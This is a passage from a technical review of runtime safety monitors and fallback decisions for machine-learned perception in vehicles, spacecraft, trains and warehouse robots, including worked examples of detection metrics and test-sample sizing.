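The car stops with 0.8 m to spare. Waiting for a fourth alarm would use another 1.4 m, and the car would hit the pedestrian. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would need the alarm much earlier. Even if the driver is watching the road, the pedestrian would have to be at least 40 m away when the first image shows the problem.

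The decision function can use the same calculation to choose a response. A milder response is acceptable if the car would still have time to stop if that response failed. At 40 m, the car has about two seconds before it must be braking fully, so it can check a second sensor or wait for more frames. At 20 m, it has almost no time left after the third alarm and should brake at once. The simple cost formula leaves out the option to wait because it is based on a single decision between accepting the output and falling back.

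These times have to be worst-case values. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that average delays are not enough for safety functions. It recommends giving every monitored condition a threshold, a response and a deadline for that response. The monitor can also crash or fall behind, so the decision function should treat a missing or outdated verdict as an alarm.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

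Stopping is a safe fallback only if the machine is safe at rest. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. Such a robot may have to set down its load, retreat or move into a stable position before it stops.

A spacecraft approaching another object cannot make itself safe by turning off its engines, because it keeps moving and may drift into its target. *Close-Proximity Operations Design, Analysis, and Validation for Non-Cooperative Targets* (Vasconcelos, Gaggi and colleagues, 2025) describes a safe approach for ClearSpace-1, a mission to capture a discarded rocket part and remove it from orbit. The target cannot cooperate, so at close range the spacecraft estimates the target's position and orientation from camera images.

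The design puts decisions at points where the spacecraft can still retreat easily. A keep-out zone surrounds the target, with a radius 50% larger than the worst-case sum of both objects' radii. Before entering it, the spacecraft holds its position and tests its close-range navigation. Staff on the ground check the control errors, the uncertainty of the position estimate and how reliably the software tracks the target. If a value is outside its limits, the spacecraft doesn't enter.

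Inside the zone, the spacecraft has to stay in an approach corridor, which limits its position and motion. If it leaves the corridor, the response is either "Cancel" or "Abort". Cancel is a controlled retreat to a holding point, from which the spacecraft can try again. Abort is a more aggressive manoeuvre for cases where safety is at risk. It puts the spacecraft on a passively safe trajectory, which avoids the target without further control. Close to the target, Cancel is no longer safe enough, so any departure from the corridor leads to Abort. Beyond the point of no return, Abort is impossible too.

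Any warning about the camera's position estimate must therefore come before the point of no return. The spacecraft makes its last go/no-go decision, for the capture itself, without waiting for the ground. It may proceed only if its sensors and position estimate are working reliably and it is in the corridor. The corridor check alone is not enough because it depends on the same estimate. If that estimate is wrong by half a metre, the spacecraft may have left the corridor without triggering either response.

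Vasconcelos and colleagues also planned the approach to avoid poor lighting and keep the Earth out of the background. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project on explainable AI for critical systems, explains in *Towards safely automating space mission operations* that a learned position estimator has to work with low-resolution greyscale images in varying light, which is why such planning helps. In the project's simulated docking demonstration, a safety module repeatedly assessed whether docking was still feasible. AIKO, the company that led this work, reports in *SAFEXPLAIN* that diagnostics detected every anomaly its engineers introduced, including noise and delayed images, but it gives no false-alarm rate.

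### Selecting an action by cause

A single alarm score can indicate how risky it is to accept an output, but not which response would help. Ferreira and colleagues match the response to the cause of the failure. If fog, glare or water drops degrade the image, software can try to restore it and run the network again. If a camera breaks, the machine can use a backup. Neither response helps a network identify an object it has no class for, so the machine has to act safely without knowing what the object is. For the example car, this means keeping clear of the occupied space or stopping.

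Overturned trucks and people in unfamiliar clothing are harder cases, because the network may not recognise them even though it has classes for them. Ferreira and colleagues write that image restoration and backup sensors cannot solve this problem. A LiDAR check that only detects occupied space could still prevent a collision.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the kind of problem they detect and applies this scheme to a system that finds the runway during landing. The first kind detects that the machine is outside its specified operating conditions. The second detects inputs that meet those conditions but differ from the training data. The third detects abnormal behaviour in the model itself, including on familiar inputs. A decision function could respond to the first with a lower speed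 or a handover, to the second with more distance from the unfamiliar object, and to the third with another sensor or model, although the alarms may overlap.

Elkan's rule shows when knowing the cause of an alarm is valuable. The expected cost of an action is its average cost across all possible causes, weighted by the probability of each cause. Suppose an alarm is equally likely to come from glare or an unknown object, and the costs are as follows.

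| Action | Cost if the cause is glare | Cost if the cause is an unknown object |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the image and run the detector again | 2 | 30 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 |

Without information about the cause, the car should always stop, because stopping has a cost of 10 and restoring the image has an expected cost of 16. With a perfect diagnosis, it would restore the image after glare and stop for an unknown object, which reduces the average cost to 6. If the diagnosis is right 80% of the time for both causes, the average cost is 8.8. If it is right less than about 71% of the time, stopping has the lower expected cost even when the diagnosis is "glare", so the car should ignore the diagnosis and stop.

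The diagnosis also takes time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that high-risk operation should not continue unchanged just because the cause is uncertain. A cautious decision function would therefore slow the system down as soon as the risk is too high, and use the diagnosis only to choose what to do next. If there is no time for a diagnosis, it should stop the system.

An explanation of the network can indicate a contradiction, as when the body-part rule detects a leg without a person, and it can also indicate where the problem is. The car might need to brake for a possible leg in its lane, but it could just keep more distance from one on the far pavement. However, a saliency map alone does not identify the cause of an error. A simple brightness check can detect one such cause, glare.

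The case for choosing actions based on the cause of a failure is so far mainly an engineering argument. Ferreira and colleagues explain why different failures need different remedies, but do not compare this approach with a decision function that uses a single score. The explanation monitors described earlier do not settle the question either. FAME, for example, reports which rule was broken when it raises an alarm, but its test measured how many failures it caught, not whether this information led to better actions.

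To test whether knowing the suspected cause helps, researchers could run the same drives with the same monitors, giving one decision function only the combined score and another both the score and the suspected cause. They could then compare collisions and time spent in fallback. A third version should get its causes from simple checks of brightness, sensor health and operating conditions, since any benefit might come from those checks rather than from explaining the network.

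## What do complete systems look like?

A complete system carries data from a sensor to a brake, motor or thruster, with monitors and a decision function in between. SAFEXPLAIN, the EU project behind the simulated docking demonstration, aimed to include explanations in such systems. Engineers have designed three comparable systems around more conventional signals, for a test car, a warehouse and a fleet of mobile robots.

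### Three roles for learned software

SAFEXPLAIN ran from October 2022 to September 2025, with the Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinating six partners. The partners started from the problem that functional-safety standards do not fit the way developers train neural networks. *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, published on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website, covers the project's first 18 months and describes how the partners adapted the development process, the software architecture and the use of powerful computers together.

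The architecture depends on how much the machine relies on the learned component. CORDIS distinguishes three roles. The table shows each one for the example car, assuming the car also has a conventional radar function that brakes for any obstacle at the last moment.

| Role of the learned software | Example | If the network misses a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Gives complementary information | The network tells the driver what kind of obstacle is ahead | The radar function still brakes as usual |
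| Intervenes in safety management | The network can make the radar function brake earlier | The car brakes late and hard |
| Implements the safety function | The car has no radar function and brakes only for what the network detects | The car does not brake unless a monitor raises an alarm |

The partners planned increasingly complex safety patterns for these levels of use, according to the project description on CORDIS. If the network only informs the driver, engineers mainly have to show that it cannot interfere with the radar function, but if it implements the safety function, safety depends on the network, its monitor and the fallback.

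### Three questions about trust

To decide whether to trust an output, the system has to check three things, and by March 2024 the partners had identified methods for each. The first is whether the input differs from the training data. CORDIS gives the example of a dog appearing in a scene when the system was trained to identify only people. The second is whether the model's outputs are reliable for this input, since it can fail even on images that resemble its training data. The third is whether the input contains enough information, which it may not if objects overlap.

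Suppose two pedestrians are standing one behind the other, 20 m ahead of the example car. The scene is ordinary and the network usually detects pedestrians well, but the person at the back is almost completely hidden. More training would not help much because the image barely shows that person, but a later frame from a slightly different angle might help.

An ensemble can help distinguish these problems. Disagreement between its networks suggests that the models are unreliable, in which case the car could rely on another sensor. If the networks share the same uncertainty, that suggests the image is ambiguous, and the car could slow down until it has a better view.

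SAFEXPLAIN uses "explain" broadly. In its description on CORDIS, the project promises approaches "to explain whether predictions can be trusted". An image's distance from the training data can help answer that question, but it doesn't show which part of the image led to the output. So part of what the project calls explanation is ordinary monitoring.

### The Core Demo

In June and July 2025, the SAFEXPLAIN partners presented the Core Demo, a small version of their platform. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), which reproduces a statement from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describes a common skeleton with replaceable blocks, including ones for inference, supervision and diagnostics. The inference block runs the learned model, the diagnostic blocks look for faults, and the supervision block oversees the operation.

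An engineer can replace a network that locates satellites with one that detects pedestrians and keep the rest of the architecture, but the safety evidence does not transfer as easily. An alarm threshold that works on greyscale images of a satellite may be useless on images of pedestrians in the rain, so the engineer has to choose and test the threshold again.

The partners prepared versions for space, cars and trains. In the space version, a network identifies the target satellite and estimates its position and orientation for docking, while the platform checks for sensor faults and drift, a gradual change in the data. In the car version, the software is meant to support assisted braking. The learned component influences the decision but does not make it alone, which most closely matches intervening in safety management. HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025),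 the announcement of a webinar about the Core Demo, calls the three versions "toy examples".

### Docking with injected faults

AIKO developed the space case further and showed it live in Barcelona, at an event on 23 September 2025 (AIoDP, *Trustworthy AI in Safety-Critical Systems*, 2025). The software ran on an NVIDIA Orin AGX, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The network passed its estimates of the target's position and orientation to the guidance and control software. AIKO calls the architecture "Safety Pattern 2" and says it combines redundancy, diagnostics and supervision. SAFEXPLAIN had chosen to simulate the inputs and outputs so that the partners would not have to buy costly equipment.

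The engineers injected sensor noise, delayed frames and deliberate changes to the model. Each tests a different part of the system. For instance, if the spacecraft approaches at 5 cm per second and an image arrives two seconds late, the estimated distance is wrong by 10 cm, even if the image is sharp. Comparing timestamps would detect this error, which an image-quality check would miss.

The diagnostics detected every injected anomaly, but AIKO does not give the number of trials or how long detection took. If the engineers injected each kind of fault only once, three detections out of three would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. They also chose the faults themselves, so the result is little evidence of how well the diagnostics would detect failures that nobody anticipated. AIKO concludes that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality", which is much more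 than a simulated demonstration can establish.

AIKO describes only diagnostic signals for noise, delays and model changes. It does not name a saliency map, a concept or any other specific explanation signal that ran during the demonstration. insideHPC likewise mentions only drift and sensor faults.

Much of the project's work on explanations concerned development. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* describes "explainability by design", in which developers build explanation methods into model design and training. The project also worked on supervision during operation. One deliverable listed on CORDIS covers both an explainable architecture for learned components and an architecture for online safety supervision. The project's publications include papers on ensembles, diverse redundancy and distinguishing attacks from natural sensor anomalies.

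### The train case

IKERLAN, a Spanish research centre, led the rail case. AIoDP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a network that detects people and obstacles on the track and near the train doors and estimates their positions. The network and conventional safety software together implement the safety function. The network therefore has a larger role than in the Core Demo. insideHPC describes a different rail task for that demo, which is to detect anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics.

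The same alarm requires different actions at the doors and on the track. If the monitor flags the output as unreliable while the train is standing at a platform, the train can keep its doors open and wait, which delays the service. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs about 390 m to stop, so an alarm about a person 200 m ahead comes too late to prevent a collision.

AIoDP suggests that explanations in this case may give certification authorities evidence that developers have trained the network properly, and may add diagnoses while the train is running. These were expectations from 2023, not test results.

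As the project ended, exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) made its test scenarios for all three domains public. Other researchers can use such a catalogue to choose inputs for measurements. The example car's catalogue might include a pedestrian in low sun, and engineers could count how often each monitor raises an alarm.

### Connected Dependability Cage

A team at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany installed its monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes two levels of protection for the car's perception.

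At the first level, several different networks process data from cameras, LiDAR or radar, and each produces a list of objects with their classes and positions. The Function Monitor compares the lists, but only within a "Safe Zone" around the vehicle, which it calculates from the vehicle's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. An independent majority of the networks must confirm every object in the zone before the software merges the lists and passes the result on. Two networks can disagree about a parked car 80 m away without causing an alarm if the car is outside the zone.

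The zone must extend beyond the braking distance, because the car keeps moving while the software processes a frame and the brakes build up pressure. The example car's zone would have to reach at least 16 m ahead at 50 km/h and about 7 m at 30 km/h.

At the second level, an Anomaly Monitor checks the camera images with autoencoders and related networks. If a scene looks unlike the training data, the car is supposed to switch to a fallback without machine learning. This fallback groups LiDAR points into clusters and applies geometric rules that classify rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The car can then continue with restrictions or come to a controlled stop. If the car cannot resolve the problem, a remote operator can change its settings, stop it or steer it.

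Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately in a car park. For the Function Monitor, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the picture as a truck, and the LiDAR network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop.

The car had only two networks, which cannot form a majority when they disagree. Stopping at every disagreement avoids having to decide which network is right, but it can reduce availability. Suppose each network is wrong about an object in the zone in 0.1% of frames, and the two are never wrong in the same frame. At ten frames a second, they would disagree in 72 frames an hour.

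A third network would allow a majority vote, but two camera networks with the same blind spot could then outvote a correct LiDAR network. The Function Monitor would detect the disagreement, but the design would have the voter exclude the LiDAR network for deviating from the others.

In a test of the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay down in the road. The posture was not in the training data, so the monitor raised an alarm, the car stopped and the system recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the perception network on this recording, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The second test used the same scenario, so it doesn't show whether the network would recognise other people lying on other roads. Engineers who retrain a system in this way also have to check that the perception network has learned to detect the object. If only the Anomaly Monitor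 had learned to classify the scene as normal, the alarm would disappear but the network would still miss the person.

The researchers have not yet tested the switch to the geometric fallback. A person lying in the road would be a difficult test because they do not look like an upright cylinder. The fallback might still detect an obstacle, depending on its size limits, but it could fail to identify a pedestrian.

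The remote operator's screen includes heatmaps of anomalies in the camera image. They resemble saliency maps, but they mark what is unusual in the scene rather than what led the perception network to its output. Aslam and colleagues describe them as part of the operator's display, not as an input to the car's decisions.

### NVIDIA's Halos Outside-In Safety

Halos Outside-In Safety is a software blueprint for warehouses in which fixed cameras watch the machines from outside. A perception system analyses the video and reports events, such as a person entering a restricted area. NVIDIA's *Deploy the Safety Core* explains how the software turns these events into commands.

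The Safety AI Monitor reads the same camera streams as the perception system. It learns each camera's normal image-quality values during calibration, then compares every frame with them. If a camera fogs up or someone blocks it, the monitor marks that camera invalid. The Perception Container Monitor checks whether the perception software is running properly and producing valid data. If not, the system treats all events from that software as untrusted.

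These verdicts go to the Safety Event Integrator together with the events. If two cameras show the same person, the integrator combines their alerts into one event. The Safety Decision Maker then applies rules for the particular machine and selects a command. This division lets a warehouse operator change the rules for a forklift without changing how the software combines camera data.

One of the two reference applications controls a forklift that loads trailers. If nobody is inside the trailer or near the gate, the software switches off the forklift's own safety function before the forklift enters, and switches it on again when the forklift leaves. NVIDIA does not explain why in its instructions, but a protective sensor would probably react to the trailer's walls and keep stopping the forklift.

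The learned perception can therefore switch off another protection. If it misses a worker in the trailer, the forklift can enter with its safety function off. The camera monitor would not catch the error if the image was sharp, and the software monitor would not catch it if the program ran normally and produced a valid but incomplete list. A second camera might detect the worker, but that would help only if the integrator treats one sighting as enough.

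The other application, which is still a preview, measures the distance between a person and a humanoid robot. According to NVIDIA's *Safety Core Guide*, the robot works normally when the distance is more than 2 m, slows down between 2 m and 1 m, and stops below 1 m. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s while the robot approaches at 1 m/s, the distance falls from 2 m to 1 m in 0.4 seconds. The cameras, network and decision maker have to react within that time for the slower speed to be useful.

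NVIDIA's design also protects the decision and the command. The decision maker can run on a part of the chip isolated from the main processors. In the forklift application, each command carries a sequence number, a timestamp and a checksum, so the receiver can detect a lost, outdated or damaged message. The receiver also confirms each command.

The sender transmits regular signals called heartbeats to show that it is still working. The receiver's default limit is ten missing heartbeats, but NVIDIA's sample commands raise it to 100. If heartbeats were due every 0.1 seconds, the higher limit would mean a wait of ten seconds, during which a forklift moving at 2 m/s would travel 20 m. An engineer who copies the sample should check this setting.

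Once the decision maker enters a safe state, it stays there and repeats the safe command until an operator releases it. This prevents the machine from restarting when a fault disappears only briefly, but a false alarm can keep the machine stopped until someone arrives. NVIDIA reports on a product page that TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, successfully inspected the safety concept for trailer loading. Inspecting a concept does not measure how often the system misses workers or raises false alarms.

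### Amazon's runtime safety supervisor

Amazon is developing a supervisor for robots that carry goods through warehouses at up to 2 m/s. Gianpiero Negri, who heads robot safety there, presented the design at an MIT workshop. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) derives it from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers look for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation even if no component is broken. For example, a command to resume driving is harmless in an empty aisle but dangerous when a person is standing 0.8 m away.

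Several of his scenarios involve gradual changes that a check on a single frame could miss. In one, new lighting lowers the perception system's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months, which more than quadruples its error rate. In another, a warehouse runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 ms. A robot moving at 2 m/s then travels 36 cm during the delay, up from 4 cm.

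Negri compares a new supervisor with an existing design in which the robot can only drive normally or make an emergency stop. The new supervisor has three parts. A monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs, drift, delays and failing sensors. A state predictor uses a virtual model of the robot to estimate future risk. A decision engine can change the robot's mode, slow it down or stop it. The robot must confirm each safety command within 10 ms, and the supervisor repeats an unconfirmed command up to three times.

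Negri sets a numerical limit for each requirement. The robot must stay at or below 1 m/s within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 m. When the controller detects a person within braking distance, it must issue a stop command within 100 ms in 95% of cases. If the monitor finds an unfamiliar input, the robot has up to two seconds to slow to 0.5 m/s. Slowing steadily from 2 m/s, it would travel 2.5 m in that time.

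This is a long way if the perception system has missed a person. The short deadline for stopping applies only after the robot has detected someone, and detection may fail on unfamiliar inputs. In one of Negri's scenarios, the network fails on people in yellow vests because its training data did not properly represent them. If such a person were standing 2 m ahead, the robot could meet its two-second deadline and still hit them.

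Negri also relies on the existing perception system and its training, not the supervisor, to improve detection and meet the requirement for it. That requirement is to detect 98% of hazards in 50,000 scenarios, which allows 1,000 misses. He writes that the architecture satisfies all eight requirements, but this describes the design, because the simulation work is continuing. As of March 2026, neither a 30-day pilot with ten robots nor a six-month trial with 120 had been scheduled.

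### How the designs differ

| System | What it monitors | What makes the decision | Fallback | Explanation signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFEXPLAIN, space case | Sensor noise, delays, model changes | A safety control module assesses whether docking is feasible | AIKO does not specify the manoeuvre | None named for the demonstration |
| Connected Dependability Cage | Disagreement between networks, unfamiliar scenes | An onboard reaction component, with a remote operator for unresolved problems | Geometric LiDAR perception or a controlled stop; only emergency stops tested | Anomaly heatmaps for the operator |
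| Halos Outside-In Safety | Camera quality, perception software | A rule-based decision maker, on an isolated processor if required | A safe state that an operator must release | None described |
| Amazon's supervisor | Unfamiliar inputs, drift, delays, sensor health | A decision engine, with manual override | Another mode, lower speed or emergency stop | None described |

The hardest case for all four is a person whom the network misses in a clear, familiar-looking image. The Dependability Cage can catch the miss if its other network detects the person, and Halos can if another camera has a better view. In SAFEXPLAIN's design, the check on the model's reliability would have to catch it. Amazon's monitor would have little to react to, and a state predictor that relies on the same perception data would also miss the person.

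Halos and Amazon's supervisor show the operator which part of the system has a problem, such as a blocked camera. This helps to select a response, but the information comes from checks on sensors and software, not from an explanation of the network. In the Core Demo, an engineer could add a saliency or concept score as another diagnostic block alongside the existing checks. The supervision block would then need a rule for what to do when only that score raises an alarm.

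## How can one show that a monitored system is safer?

Suppose an engineer adds a saliency score to the example car's existing checks, and in a test the score rises before most perception failures. To show that the added score makes the car safer, the engineer has to measure how well the monitor performs, compare the whole car with and without it, and then convince an independent assessor that the results will hold on the road.

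### Detection scores

A monitor's true-positive rate is the share of failures it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs it flags. Both depend on the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor gives three failures the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four good outputs the scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three failures and raises a false alarm on one of the four good outputs. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches all three failures at the same false-alarm rate.

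A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen good frame. In the example, the failure has the higher score in 11 of the 12 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

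AUROC lets researchers compare monitors without choosing a threshold, but a car has to use one. Most of the curve also covers false-alarm rates that no driver would accept. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, tested a monitor that used an image classifier's softmax confidence to detect unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to reject 5% of the familiar images, it caught only 28% of the unfamiliar ones, despite a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.857.

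The classifier correctly labelled 91.9% of the familiar images. The researchers then mixed in an equal number of unfamiliar images and counted every output for those as wrong. To restore the original accuracy, the monitor had to reject 77% of all the images, whereas a perfect monitor would have rejected half. The test was somewhat harsh, because some of the "unfamiliar" images showed kinds of animals and vehicles that the classifier knew.

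### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is a failure, and a monitor catches 95% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million frames, or about 28 hours of driving, contain 100 failures, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, 1% of the 999,900 good frames. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are correct.

The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common failures are (the base rate). The table shows the same monitor at different base rates.

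| Frames with a failure | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

AUROC would be the same in every row, because it uses alarm rates calculated separately for failures and good frames. Ferreira and colleagues therefore prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when one group is much larger than the other. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the same as the true-positive rate. But this area reflects performance on the road only if failures are as rare in the test data as they are on the road. Researchers often test on equal numbers of good and bad images, as in the first row.

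A monitor whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful. If every failure caused a collision, then under the earlier braking threshold of 0.1% the car should brake at each of these alarms, even though it would stop needlessly 360 times an hour. But most failures that last a single frame do no harm. If only one in 100 failures leads to a collision, the probability of a collision after an alarm is about 0.009%, and the car should not brake. So the engineer also has to know how the failures and the alarms affect the car.

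### Hazards removed, hazards remaining and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures of a monitor's effect on the whole system. Let S be the average safety score over a set of test drives and M the average progress the machine makes with its task:

safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

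residual hazard = S(perfect perception) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor).

Suppose a drive scores 1 for safety if it ends without a collision and 0 otherwise. In 1,000 drives, the car has 20 collisions without the monitor, 8 with it and none with perfect perception. The safety gain is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, and the residual hazard is 0.8%. Together they equal the 2% collision risk without the monitor. If the car spends 5% of its driving time stopped because of alarms, the availability cost is 5%.

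Guerin and colleagues tried the measures on an emergency-braking system in the CARLA simulator. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the researchers disturbed the camera image with effects such as smoke, rain or sun flare. The monitor checked the image's contrast and whether detections were consistent from frame to frame. They evaluated the monitor frame by frame and then by its effect on accidents.

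| Evaluation | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors in individual frames and rejected few good frames. But it prevented only half the accidents (the figures are consistent with four out of eight), and the car's availability fell by 80%.

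The loss is large mainly because the car stopped at once after an alarm and stayed there until the end of the 220-frame run. A single false alarm in frame 20 therefore lost the car 200 frames of driving. A car that could resume would lose much less, and ordinary driving would have fewer disturbed images than these runs did. The simulated car could stop within one frame, so a car with real brakes might have avoided fewer accidents.

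In another experiment, a false alarm could create a hazard. A drone had to choose a place for an emergency landing, and the monitor rechecked each candidate at higher resolution. If the monitor rejected them all, the drone opened its parachute where it was, even above a road. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when it was evaluated on single candidates. When the evaluation was based on where the drone finally landed, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard. In some cases the safety gain was negative because the monitor had rejected a good landing place.

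### Comparison with random alarms

A monitor can show a positive safety gain without being able to recognise errors. If it rejects 30% of all outputs at random, it rejects about 30% of the wrong ones. Engineers should therefore compare the share of wrong outputs it rejects with the share of correct outputs it rejects.

A monitor can have a positive safety gain and still do no better than random rejection. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that used the internal values of an image classifier, and its safety gain was 0.074. The classifier was wrong about 32.5% of the images. The published figures imply that the monitor rejected about 23% of both the wrong and the correct outputs, so rejecting outputs at random at the same rate would have worked just as well. A monitor with an autoencoder rejected 57% of the wrong outputs and 45% of the correct ones.

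The same calculation changes the assessment of the runway-detection system built by Dario and colleagues, who combined three monitors. One checked whether the aircraft's position and orientation were within the permitted range. Another compared the image's brightness, saturation, edges and level of detail with those of the training images. The last checked whether values from the network's final layer fell within the ranges recorded for correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images.

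| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and orientation | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Together, the monitors lowered the share of images with an undetected error from 20.2% to 10.5%. But rejecting the same number of images at random would have lowered it to about 12%. Only the check on internal values clearly distinguished wrong outputs from correct ones. The position check is also meant to keep the aircraft within its specified conditions, so it can be worth having even if it is a poor indicator of errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

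### Thresholds and new disturbances

A threshold that works for one disturbance may fail for another. Dario and colleagues also tested their monitors on images with added blur, fog, noise and excessive brightness. The next table shows the results for the check on image properties. They had set its thresholds at the extremes of the training images and kept them the same in every test.

| Disturbance | Images with a network error | Images rejected | Errors caught |
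|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% |
| Light noise | 32% | more than 99% | 100% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 95% | 96% |

The network did about equally badly on images with defocus blur and frosted blur, but the monitor rejected all the images with defocus blur and only a fifth of those with frosted blur. Frosted blur apparently left the four image properties within their usual ranges. An engineer who had tested only defocus blur and noise would have concluded that the monitor catches every error. In strong fog, the monitor caught most errors by rejecting nearly every image, although the network was still right on 71% of them.

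The check on internal values had a different weakness. It caught 20% of the network's errors on undisturbed images but only 6% under strong noise, when the network's error rate rose to 82%.

Engineers can test for this problem by leaving out whole types of disturbance when they set the threshold. For example, they might set it using blur, fog and noise, test it on images with frost, and then repeat with a different type left out. The worst result is more informative than the average, because nobody knows which disturbance the car will meet next. This test still covers only the disturbances that someone thought to include.

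Henriksson and colleagues made an early attempt at a common test protocol. Their protocol has six test cases, each with familiar and unfamiliar images, such as sunny and foggy highways, or day and night driving. Developers may build the monitor from the training data and the network, but the unfamiliar images must not influence it. Researchers comparing monitors must use the same network for all of them. They report four plots and seven numbers, including AUROC, the true-positive rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the share of images the monitor can accept before it accepts an unfamiliar one.

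An autoencoder trained on simulated sunny highways achieved an AUROC of 1 for both fog and city streets. Plots of its scores showed that the city images were closer to the familiar ones and therefore harder to separate, a difference the AUROC did not reflect. The last of the numbers above was 0.5 for fog and 0.62 for the city, the highest possible value in each test. The city value was higher only because that test contained fewer unfamiliar images.

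The protocol mainly tests whether monitors recognise unfamiliar images. Only the measures that involve the network's accuracy also reflect its errors. The published results cover three of the six cases, and none of these three uses real driving footage.

### How much testing is enough?

If a test produces no failures, the failure rate is probably low, but it may not be zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

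(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For example, after 3,000 encounters with pedestrians without a failure, the limit is about one in 1,000. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

This quickly leads to impractical amounts of testing. To show that a car causes at most one fatal collision per 100 million kilometres, engineers would have to drive 300 million kilometres without one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would take almost seven years to cover that distance, and a major software update during that time would make the earlier results less relevant.

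The trials also have to be independent, and neighbouring frames are not. Three million frames take 83 hours to record. If the car meets a new situation every ten seconds, those frames contain about 30,000 independent trials, and the limit rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

A monitor can reduce testing because engineers can test the network and the monitor separately. Suppose they want to show that at most one encounter in 10,000 contains a perception failure without an alarm. Testing the combination directly takes 30,000 encounters. They could instead show that the network fails in at most one encounter in 1,000 and that the monitor misses at most 10% of failures. The first takes 3,000 encounters, and the second takes 29 failures that all trigger an alarm.

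If the network did not fail in 3,000 encounters, engineers have to provoke those 29 failures with fog, glare or a simulator, and a monitor may recognise provoked failures more easily than the ones that happen on the road. Small samples also leave much uncertainty. Yang and Wang's monitor caught 29 of 31 failures, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 79% to 99%, even for failures of the kind they provoked.

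The Bureau of Indian Standards document ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 likewise recommends deriving the amount of test data from the target failure rate and the required confidence. It suggests repeating the final test of a stopping function several times on site, but using a large database to test a function that detects people. After approval, the system's incident statistics provide further evidence.

### How much depends on the learned component?

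An assessor needs to know how much safety depends on the learned component and whether accepted methods exist for checking it. The Bureau of Indian Standards document provides a classification for this, with usage levels that describe the role of the AI technology.

| Level | Role of the AI technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | The car brakes when the network detects a pedestrian |
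| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A learned monitor provides a diagnosis |
| B1 | Used only in development, with automated decisions possible in the resulting function | A learning tool generates the rules for braking |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool helps engineers find weaknesses |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A learned speed planner makes emergency braking less frequent |
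| D | Separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function | A learned music recommender runs on another computer |

The example car's pedestrian detector belongs to level A1, because the car relies on it to brake. If a conventional LiDAR function provided all the necessary emergency braking and the network only made the drive smoother, the network would belong to level C.

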